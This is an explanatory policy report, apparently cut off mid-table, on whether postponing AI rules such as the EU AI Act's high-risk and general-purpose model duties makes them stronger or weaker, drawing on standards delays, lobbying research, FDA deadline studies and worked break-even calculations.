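# Does delaying AI rules improve or weaken their safety requirements?

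## The rules at issue and the ways they can be delayed

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually start to apply some time after a legislature adopts them, so that companies can prepare and authorities can hire staff. Lawmakers often then postpone the start date, usually because the technical documents companies need in order to comply are not ready. Supporters of delay say that applying a rule before its instructions exist causes confusion, and that a few extra months lead to a better rule. Critics answer that companies and governments use those months to renegotiate what the legislature had settled, so the rule that takes effect demands less than the one it adopted.

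Readers can settle this disagreement at least partly by comparing a rule's text before and after a delay: what it covers, how precisely it states what companies must do, who checks compliance, and whether an authority can punish violations. A missed deadline alone is not evidence for either side.

Most of the evidence comes from the European Union, which has a broad AI law and a long record of delaying other technical laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on personal data, the MiFID II rules on financial markets and the regulation on medical devices. A smaller and more recent set of cases comes from US states.

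### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, amended and adopted it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels by the harm they could do, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The bottom level covers systems with little or no risk, for which the Act sets no rules. The level just above that covers systems with transparency duties, such as image generators whose output must carry a machine-readable mark.

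High-risk systems, one level below the banned ones, face the strictest requirements of any lawful systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, as sorting job applications and credit scoring are. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that other EU law already regulates and that an outside body must assess. Annex I lists those laws, which cover medical devices among other products. The requirements start to apply on different dates for the two groups.

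During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. All providers of these models have some duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls GPAI models with systemic risk, have more. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though that threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

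The safety duties for these frontier models stand in Article 55, and they are short. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources;
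- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, "without undue delay";
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on.

None of the four duties includes a number, a named test or a fixed deadline. A company could claim to have done adversarial testing whether it spent an afternoon or six months attacking its own model. How demanding Article 55 is depends almost entirely on how "state of the art" and "adequate" are defined, which the Act leaves to other documents.

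### Why the instructions arrive after the law

The EU has deliberately divided the work this way for forty years. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission traced the method to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which product legislation would contain only essential requirements and technical standards would supply the detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR and the EU's other digital laws, borrows this model from product safety law.

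A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC. These are private bodies whose experts draft by consensus in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. When a standard is finished, the Commission assesses whether it reflects the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only after citation does the standard carry a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. This is very valuable to companies because they can follow a checklist instead of arguing about what "adequate" means.

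Standard-setting is also slow, partly because drafters cannot finish until they know the law's requirements. To give them an early start on the AI Act, the Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, but it had to replace the request in June 2025 to match the final text. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the new one of August 2025. Reaching consensus among many experts takes time, as does the final review. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval of the first standard, on quality management, to June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, once the Commission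 had published its decision. This was forty-one months after the first request, with the other standards still in development.

Under the Act's original timetable, most of the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. Companies could not have relied on any cited standard on that date, although the need for standards to come first was known. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) reports the view of the Commission's research centre that publishing the standards before August 2026 was crucial.

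Standards for GPAI models are even further behind, since the Commission had not requested them by October 2026. In their place is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 and whose safety chapter spells out the Article 55 duties. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so a company that has signed it has a good argument that it complies, but no guarantee that the Commission will agree.

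Whoever writes the technical standards decides much of what the law will cost and achieve, so people fight over them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and asked that the public be able to see which experts work for whom. The Commission answered that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content, and that it exercises control by monitoring their work and reviewing the result. The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Extra time for standards therefore extends a process that outsiders cannot easily observe, a fact that either side of the argument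 about delay can use.

### The dates as they stand in December 2026

The table below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. Two later deadlines for older products come from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, by the law firm Kennedys, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

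| Date | What starts | Change made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | None |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, a duty on staff AI literacy, and the first eight bans | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models, including Article 55 | None |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; most transparency duties; enforcement, including fines for GPAI providers | None |
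| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New ban |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
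| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products under Annex I | Moved from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | None |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance of AI components in certain large EU-wide IT systems | None |

The frontier-model duties kept their date throughout. The high-risk duties moved by sixteen months for listed uses and by twelve for regulated products.

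### Five things that people call a delay

Newspapers and lobbyists use "delay" for arrangements that have little in common beyond a late start. Five of them need separate names.

- A lead time that is kept. The legislature sets a gap between adoption and application at the outset and sticks to it. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and applied it, as planned, from 25 May 2018.
- A single postponement. The legislature moves a date it had already set, once. The EU moved the start of MiFID II from January 2017 to January 2018.
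- Repeated postponement. The new date does not hold either. The EU has extended the deadlines of its medical device regulation more than once.
- Late guidance under an unmoved legal date. The Code appeared about ten weeks after its due date, while the GPAI duties still began on 2 August 2025.
- A grace period. Duties apply, but the authority cannot or will not penalise a breach. The GPAI duties bound providers from August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later.

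The ways to delay a rule differ in who has to act. Moving a date in an EU law takes a new law, which the Commission proposes and Parliament and the Council must both pass. While that bill is open, anyone involved in the negotiations can try to change other articles too. Late guidance requires no vote. The drafters miss their deadline, the law stays the same, and companies have fewer weeks to read the guidance before they must comply. A lead time or grace period in the original text was agreed when the law was passed, so nobody has to reopen the law to get it. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the parts of the Act that applied on 2 August 2026. The grace period for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models ended on schedule.

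One kind of delay can also turn into another. The high-risk rules began with an ordinary lead time of two or three years, but the standards for them ran late. The legislature then cited the missing standards and national authorities as its reason for postponing the rules.

The 2026 amendment uses "grace period" differently, to mean an exemption for products already on the market. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk duties for years, unless the vendor intends it for public authorities, in which case the 2030 deadline applies. Under the original date, the same tool would have had to comply from its first sale. Postponing the start by sixteen months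 thus also extends the exemption to products first sold during those months.

### What "better" and "weaker" mean

A rule can get better or worse in several ways at once, and arguments about delay often go wrong because each side looks at a different change. Six tests cover most of what matters for safety.

*Scope* is the range of companies, products and risks the rule covers. *Precision* is how much two competent readers would agree on whether a given company had complied. Article 55 is imprecise by this measure. *Bindingness* is how strongly the rule obliges a company to comply. A statutory duty is more binding than a commitment that a company is free to decline, and within a single document "shall" is more binding than "may consider".

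*Independent checking* means that somebody other than the company examines the evidence. The Act leaves open whether frontier models need this. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a company's own staff may be enough. *Timing of disclosure* concerns when a regulator or the public learns what the company knows. A safety report can still affect a model's release if it reaches the AI Office beforehand, but three months later it can only lead to a correction. *Enforceability* depends on whether an authority has the legal power, staff and information to establish a breach and penalize it.

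A precise rule can still be weak. For example, a rule that requires exactly one ten-minute test is very precise but nearly worthless. Precision also depends on enforcement, since a detailed duty that no authority can penalise may change little in a company that would rather not comply. A rule's scope can also change while its wording stays the same. The 10^25 threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow, so a legislature that raises it might be narrowing the rule or only keeping its scope constant.

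A rule can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose a statute says, "The provider shall test the model before release." This rule is binding and covers every provider and every danger, but it doesn't specify what counts as a test, who runs it or who sees the result. A provider could arguably comply by having one employee casually prompt the model for an hour.

Officials then rewrite the sentence to be more precise. The provider must now run twelve listed evaluations before release and send the scores to the authority within thirty days after release. An inspector can check the company's file against the list, which makes the rule easier to enforce. The earlier version required no disclosure, so even late disclosure is a partial gain. But the rule no longer requires any test for dangers outside the list. If models acquire a new hazardous ability next spring, a provider can lawfully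 ignore it until somebody amends the list.

A narrower version of the rule could keep the vague word "test" but apply it only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and require the provider to bring in a qualified evaluator independent of the company. Most providers would no longer be covered, and the few that were could not rely on their own testing. This version would protect the public better than the original if nearly all the danger came from the largest models, but it would protect people less each year if smaller models reached the same abilities two years later.

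The officials behind either rewrite could truthfully say they had strengthened the rule, while a critic could correctly point to tests on which they had weakened it. Any single overall score would depend on an unstated judgement about which test matters most. It is more useful to say which tests a change improved, which it worsened, and how much each test plausibly mattered for safety.

### The rule that nobody can observe

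A law may be weaker on most of the six tests after a delay without the delay having weakened it. The effect of a delay is the difference between the rule that emerged and the rule that would have emerged without it, and we can't observe the second. Comparing the text before and after the delay instead measures the combined effect of everything that changed in the meantime, including elections, lobbying, trade disputes, new products and second thoughts.

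The same pressure often produces both the delay and the weakening, so it is hard to show that one caused the other. A government that thinks a law is too expensive will want it to start later and require less, and if it had failed to get the delay, it might have pushed harder for weaker requirements. It is just as hard to show that a delay improved a rule. If guidance gets better over an extra year, the drafters may have used the year well, or testing methods may simply have matured. In the second case, a rule that started on time could have been revised later to include the same advances.

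The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk dates also weakened a duty that had not been delayed, and it tightened other rules. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The amendment requires them only to take measures that support such understanding, and it states that they don't have to guarantee a specific level of it in any individual. The same law added a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images and gave the AI Office detailed powers to inspect certain AI systems.

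Even so, the postponement may have contributed to the softening of the literacy duty. The same bill made both changes, and the approaching date of 2 August 2026 gave everyone a reason to pass it quickly. Without the need to move the dates, there might have been no bill, or a slower one that gave opponents more time to organise. The text of the law does not show whether the duty would have been softened without the postponement.

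Some kinds of evidence are more informative than a simple before-and-after comparison. Dated drafts can show whether a requirement was removed during the extra time or before it began. Submissions and leaked positions can show who asked for a change and when. If the official reason for the delay was missing guidance, researchers can check whether the guidance then arrived. They can also compare the delayed parts of a law with parts that started on time under the same political conditions, such as the literacy duty. Each kind of evidence leaves room for doubt, and there are too few comparable laws for the doubt to average out. A causal claim about any one delay should rest on at least two kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

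## The argument that waiting produces better rules

People who ask for a delay are making a prediction. They expect a rule that starts later, with technical guidance in place, to work better than the same rule started on time without it. The prediction depends on four premises:

1. Companies cannot comply well until technical guidance exists.
2. Extra time will produce that guidance.
3. The legal duty will stay intact in the meantime.
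4. The harm during the wait will be smaller than the gain from better compliance afterwards.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. Waiting achieves nothing if the guidance never arrives, and if legislators reduce the duty in the meantime, companies get good guidance for following a weaker rule.

### The July 2025 letter

On 3 July 2025 about fifty European business leaders asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published their letter. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French model developer Mistral. They wanted the pause to cover the high-risk duties, then due in August 2026, and the GPAI duties, due thirty days after the letter. By then the Code was two months late, and the standards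 for high-risk systems were also late.

The complaint about missing guidance makes sense from a company's side. Without a standard, engineers at a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants have to guess which bias tests a regulator will accept. The firm pays for the work twice if they guess wrong, so engineers who expect to guess wrong may do as little as possible until the standard comes out.

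*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) replied directly to the letter a week later. Laura Caroli had worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and took part in the talks on the Code. They quoted a similar letter of 30 June, in which 33 start-up founders and investors wrote that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". They answered that Articles 53 and 55 of the Act already set out the GPAI duties, and that companies had known the text and the start date for about a year. The Code was only an optional way to comply, and participants in the drafting had already seen an overview of its final text. The Commission published the Code hours after the article appeared.

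Caroli and Uuk also argued that the strictest duties would apply to only a handful of companies, many of which had already published safety frameworks under voluntary commitments from a summit in Seoul. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry practice. A delay would mainly penalise the companies that had prepared on time.

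For frontier models, the reply is more convincing than the letter, because a few large companies with specialist safety staff could build on what they were already doing, and the Commission could not fine them for another year. The reply is less convincing in its claim that the articles themselves were enough. Article 55 is so imprecise that a company could read it a year in advance and still not know how much testing would satisfy the AI Office.

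The letter's case is stronger on high-risk systems, which the reply hardly discusses. The duties for these systems apply to ordinary businesses in many industries, including some with no experience of testing AI, and no finished standard existed for those duties. The signatories weakened their case by asking for one pause to cover both sets of duties, although guidance for only one set was days away.

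The Commission refused the next day. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no grace period, there is no pause". That was true of the dates, but GPAI providers still had their first year without fines.

### Whether the duty stays the same

The signatories wanted the two-year pause partly to give companies time to prepare and partly for "further simplification of the new rules". They wrote that a pause would create room to find ways to simplify the rules for GPAI models and high-risk systems, and EU digital rules more broadly, and they offered the Commission detailed proposals.

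Simplification can be harmless, as when a company no longer has to file the same risk report under two laws. But it can also mean removing a test or exempting a group of companies, and the signatories did not specify in their letter which changes they had in mind. In Out-Law's *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the lawyer Nils Rauer pointed out that the signatories accepted the need for a regulatory framework and were worried about legal certainty. That is a fair reading of half the letter, but what they asked for in the other half would have reduced certainty, since a company cannot prepare for duties that legislators are still rewriting.

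Out-Law reported that the Commission was already consulting on possible changes to the high-risk rules, including which systems they should cover, so a rewrite was a real possibility. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), which 52 experts, academics and organisations sent to the Commission on 9 July, opposed both delaying the Act and reopening it, and treated the two as parts of the same threat.

A legislature can delay rules without changing what they require. Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes how the EU postponed parts of two corporate sustainability laws in 2025. The directive that postponed them took less than seven weeks from proposal to publication. A bill that only changes dates gives negotiators little else to trade, and a short procedure gives them little time to add things. The Commission can still propose a second bill that changes the duties before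 they take effect.

### Evidence that haste harms

Supporters of delay can point to evidence that officials make worse decisions in a hurry. The best-known study concerns medicines. In 1992 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Drug companies agreed to pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to decide nine in ten applications on time. It had six months for priority drugs and twelve for standard drugs, reduced to ten from 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

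In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later required a "black-box" warning, its most serious label warning, or the drug left the market for safety reasons. They found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

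The FDA rejected the conclusion. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes the agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, as saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." She added that the agency could always refuse approval if it doubted a drug's safety. The FDA also found mistakes in the study's data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The corrected figures, for approvals between 1993 and 2005, were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

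The correction cut the ratio to three, from nearly five. That is still a large difference, but it comes from about 13 problem drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few warnings could change it noticeably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to approvals up to 2007 and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The researchers suggested that reviewers short of time neglect the last stage of the review, when they settle the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks.

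Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data also contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they cleaned the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the first study, so neither side in this exchange was disinterested.

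*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) provides some independent support from rushes that no law creates. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators granted 18.6% of all approvals in December, more than double the average for any other month. Drugs approved in these end-of-period rushes had more reports of serious side effects, even after controlling for disease, year and other characteristics. Cohen and colleagues could not observe how many patients benefited from the approvals, so they left open whether the rush did harm on balance.

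The studies leave little doubt that drug regulators bunch their decisions before deadlines. Some of those decisions are probably worse as a result, though this is less certain.

This supports giving officials enough time, but it does not directly support postponing AI rules. A drug stays off the market while the FDA reviews it, so waiting mainly harms patients who could have used it. AI systems are on sale while officials write the rules, so an extra year of drafting can mean an extra year without the safeguard. Applying the drug-approval model to AI would mean keeping systems off the market until officials had reviewed them, rather than delaying the rules.

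The bunching of approvals near deadlines also raises doubts about how drafters would use extra time. Under the six-month limit, the FDA was eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. When Congress shortened the limit for standard drugs from twelve months to ten, the peak in approvals moved to the tenth month. Drafters given another year may likewise rush to finish at the end of it.

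### Whether extra time produces guidance

Studies of how US agencies write regulations are closer to the AI case. In *Deadlines in administrative law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell assembled data on deadlines that Congress and the courts had set for agencies. Deadlines sped agencies up only modestly. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to use interim final rules, which take effect before the public has had the usual chance to comment. Some courts then excused the missing steps or examined the rule less closely because the agency was short of time.

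According to Gersen and O'Connell, a deadline can lower the quality of a decision and pull staff away from other work, but it can also force a reluctant agency to do something useful that it would otherwise have put off. Removing the deadline also removes that pressure.

Regulators seem to produce better analysis when they have more time. In *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, Porat describes a study in which Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall scored about a decade of cost-benefit analyses by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The analyses were better when the agency had longer to write them and the White House had longer to review them. Porat suspects that rushed review helps explain oddities such as an oil-spill rule that also covered dairy farmers because milk contains animal fat.

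These findings concern documents that agencies finished, but postponing AI rules depends on the drafters finishing them. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) note in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that US agencies regularly miss deadlines set by Congress and never issue some required regulations. The European AI standards had also missed two deadlines by August 2025.

Whether an extension helps depends on why the drafters are late. Porat distinguishes agencies that lack time and resources from agencies that have both and choose not to act. Drafters who need six more months to run trials of a testing method will probably use the time well. If drafters are late because companies and consumer groups on the committee disagree about what the law should require, the extra time may only prolong the argument. If the duties cannot start until the standard is finished, a party that prefers no standard to a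 strict one has a reason to keep arguing. A request for delay is therefore much stronger if it names the unfinished work, the people doing it and the date on which the duties will start even if the work is not done.

### The value of deciding later

Another general reason to wait is what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open when acting now would be hard to undo and useful information is on its way. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for land development. If a government builds in a wild valley and later learns that the land was worth more undeveloped, it cannot easily restore it. If it waits, it can still build there in ten years.

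If a legislature required a particular AI safety test today, companies would hire people who know the test and build their software around it. If researchers then showed that the test misses the most serious dangers, the legislature would have to persuade everyone to start again, and it might not try. By waiting a year, it could have chosen the better test from the start. Waiting has option value only if the research could change the legislature's choice. That value is greater when a change is more likely and when a wrong choice would be harder to reverse.

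In the land example, waiting leaves the valley untouched, but postponing an AI rule leaves companies free to do things that nobody can undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. Someone who lost a job offer because of a faulty hiring tool may never find out. If the rule would prevent such harms and officials can revise it later, option value favours starting early.

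Some parts of a rule are easier to revise than others. Drafters can issue a new version of a voluntary code without amending the law. A legislature that expects to learn quickly can adopt a general duty now and leave the choice of tests to a document that officials can replace. This approach keeps most of the option value of waiting without postponing anything, although companies then face the uncertainty that the chief executives complained about.

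### How much better the later rule must be

A simple calculation shows how much improvement a delay needs to produce.

*Illustration: a sixteen-month delay.* Suppose that changes in technology will force a legislature to replace a rule T years from now, whenever the rule starts. If it starts today and gives one unit of protection a year, it gives T units in total. If it starts d years late, it has only T − d years in which to work, so it must give T / (T − d) units a year to reach the same total. The later version must therefore be better than the early one by

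d / (T − d)

to break even.

The 2026 postponement for listed high-risk uses lasts sixteen months, or about 1.33 years. If the rule is replaced ten years after its original start date, the later version must provide about 15% more protection per year to make up for the delay (1.33 / 8.67). If it is replaced after three years, the later version must provide 80% more (1.33 / 1.67). Protection here means the benefit left after subtracting the costs of compliance, and its units are invented. The calculation gives equal weight to protection now and protection later.

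Supporters of delay would object that a rule without guidance gives less than a full unit of protection a year. Suppose the early rule works at half strength for its whole life, and the delayed rule works at full strength once it starts. The delayed rule then gives slightly more protection over three years, 1.67 units to 1.5, and much more over ten years, 8.67 units to 5.

That version assumes that nobody ever repairs the early rule. If the guidance instead arrives after sixteen months in either case and brings the early rule up to full strength, the early start provides sixteen months at half strength, or two-thirds of a unit, that the delayed start does not. After that, the two rules are identical. For the delay to break even, the delayed rule would have to be better than the early rule with the same guidance added.

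The table gives the strength that the delayed rule must reach in each case, where 100% is a rule working as intended.

| How the early rule works | 3 years before replacement | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength throughout | 180% | 136% | 115% |
| Half strength throughout | 90% | 68% | 58% |
| Half strength for 16 months, then full strength with added guidance | 140% | 118% | 108% |

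If officials can add guidance to a rule already in force, supporters of delay need to show that the rule's first months would do more harm than good, or that an early start would cause lasting damage. Companies might withdraw useful products because they cannot tell what is lawful, or spend heavily on a design that a later standard rules out. If the first months would do net harm, delay avoids that harm even if the early and delayed rules are identical afterwards. If companies comply badly without guidance but still prevent some harm at a reasonable cost, that is a reason to issue the guidance sooner rather than postpone the rule.

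### Fast technical change

Both sides cite the speed of AI development, and it strengthens both arguments. When researchers are learning quickly, a year of waiting yields more knowledge, so the later rule can be much better. But the same progress makes any rule obsolete sooner, so the better rule has fewer years to make up for the delay.

Suppose the early rule would have worked at full strength, and each year of waiting improves the rule by a fraction g of its original strength. A delay of d years then improves the rule by g × d, which must exceed the break-even value of d / (T − d). Dividing both sides by d shows that a delay is worthwhile only if g × (T − d) is greater than 1.

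If a rule will be replaced in ten years and improves by 12% for each year of waiting, a sixteen-month delay is barely worthwhile. It leaves 8.67 years of use, and 0.12 × 8.67 is 1.04, just above the break-even value of 1. If everything happens twice as fast, so that the rule improves by 24% a year but is replaced in five years, the same delay is no longer worthwhile, since 0.24 × 3.67 is 0.88. The faster improvement doesn't make up for the rule's shorter life because the sixteen months take up a larger share of it.

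The numbers would be different if learning sped up more than obsolescence did. That might happen if researchers found a testing method that worked for several generations of models. It is less likely if they mostly learn about the weaknesses of current models, because that knowledge goes out of date with the models.

Some parts of a rule also go out of date faster than others. A duty to test models with "state of the art" tools could remain sensible for a decade, while a list of named tests might need replacing every year. Postponing the whole rule until the list is ready delays the longer-lasting duty by years to finish the part that will go out of date first.

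## The argument that waiting weakens rules

Critics of delay doubt that a legal duty will stay the same while drafters finish the guidance, as the case for waiting assumes. They argue that postponing a law gives its opponents another chance to weaken it when fewer people are paying attention. When the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, the magazine Verdict (2025) urged Parliament and the Council not to let procedural convenience "become a cover for permanent dilution".

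Five mechanisms could produce this result, together or alone. Each predicts something that researchers could check.

### How a delay could weaken a rule

Companies can keep lobbying for longer than the people whom a rule protects. A vendor of hiring software has a lot at stake in one rule and already pays lawyers to track it. Each job applicant has little at stake and has probably never heard of the rule, so applicants depend on a few charities that have other laws to track too. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in 1965. Campaign groups cited by Verdict put the big technology companies' lobbying in Brussels at more than €151 million in 2025. If long contests favour whoever can afford to keep lobbying, changes to a rule should favour business more as time passes, and public-interest groups should make up a shrinking share of participants.

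A bill that postpones a law's start date can also change its other articles. If this matters, safety requirements should weaken more after a postponement than after a lead time that is kept as planned or after late guidance, though companies also lobbied on the Code, which was late.

By the time a delayed rule takes effect, the majority that passed it may no longer exist. Elections replace legislators, and those who traded their support for something else have already received it. Until the rule applies, it has only its original supporters and lacks the defenders it would gain later, such as auditors who earn fees from it and companies that have paid to comply and want their competitors to pay too. A postponement that runs past an election should therefore be riskier than one that does not.

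Companies that prepare early lose money when the deadline is delayed, especially if the requirements then change. Competitors that did nothing avoid the expense. If companies learn from this, fewer will probably be ready for the next deadline or the next law.

Finally, each postponement makes another one easier to believe in.

Suppose that preparing early costs a company €200,000, and that being unprepared on the start date costs €500,000 in rushed work and lost sales. If the company thinks the date will hold with probability p, waiting costs it p × €500,000 on average, so preparing early saves money only if p is above 40%. If one postponement lowers the company's estimate of p from 80% to 50%, and a second lowers it to 30%, the company will prepare after the first postponement but not after the second. If most companies reason this way, officials will find shortly before the start date that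 the industry is not ready, which gives them a legitimate reason to postpone a third time.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats early preparation as wasted if the date moves. In practice, much of that work remains useful if the duties stay the same. Companies therefore have most reason to wait when they expect legislators to change the duties as well as the date.

### Who gets rule texts changed

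An ideal study would compare many postponed rules with similar rules that started on time. The closest research is narrower and examines whose requests lead to changes in a rule's text. Much of it comes from the United States, where federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish a final version. Researchers can compare the two versions and read the comments to see what people asked for.

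Yackee and Yackee (2006) measured commenters' influence on more than 30 rules, using almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposed and final texts. Only comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules, and that influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

Companies seem to have a similar advantage at the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews many rules before agencies can issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.

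The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reports in *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* that 65% of the people at meetings about rules under review represented regulated industries and 12% represented public-interest groups. It also found that rules discussed at such meetings were 29% more likely to change. Of the reviews that involved outside lobbying, 12% ran past the 120-day limit. That figure does not establish that lobbying caused the delays. Lobbyists may slow reviews down, or controversial rules may attract lobbyists and also take longer.

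Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, analysed 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. This finding could support either side on delay, because legislators pay little attention to a rule awaiting its start date but more to a bill to postpone it.

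Attention from legislators does not always restrain lobbyists, however. The political scientists Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists "subsidize" sympathetic legislators who want to challenge an agency's decisions. Challenging an agency takes time and expertise that most legislators lack, so a group that supplies both can get a legislator to intervene when they otherwise would not.

Public-interest groups also win sometimes. In an interview in Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar says agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially comments from coalitions of very different organisations. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) summarises policy historians' accounts of major US policy changes. The historians often credited advocacy groups rather than the much more numerous business groups, and the influence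 they reported did not grow as the number of lobbyists rose.

These results are compatible with those of Yackee and Yackee, because historians study major policy changes, while the comment studies examine the wording of individual rules. Advocates may do relatively well while a law is in the news, and businesses may do better once the work turns to details. That would fit the critics' argument, since a postponement gives people more time to argue about details. These studies support the claim that businesses have an advantage, but none measured whether a longer wait increases that advantage or leads to weaker rules.

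### The sustainability directives

Two corporate sustainability laws that the EU postponed in 2025 directly test the reopening mechanism. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to publish information about their social and environmental effects. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains, and to act on what they find.

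On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed one bill to postpone the two laws and another to reduce their requirements. Parliament and the Council passed the first in April as *Directive (EU) 2025/794*, the "stop-the-clock" directive. It gave most companies under the reporting law two more years and moved the first due diligence duties from July 2027 to July 2028.

According to the preamble, legislators wanted the pause to give companies time to prepare and to take account of guidelines that the Commission had not yet written. They also wanted to spare companies the "unnecessary and avoidable costs" of reporting under rules that the Commission was already trying to simplify.

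Ten months later, Parliament and the Council adopted the second bill as *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). The table shows the main changes in coverage.

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting law: companies covered | Those meeting two of three limits: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet | Those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
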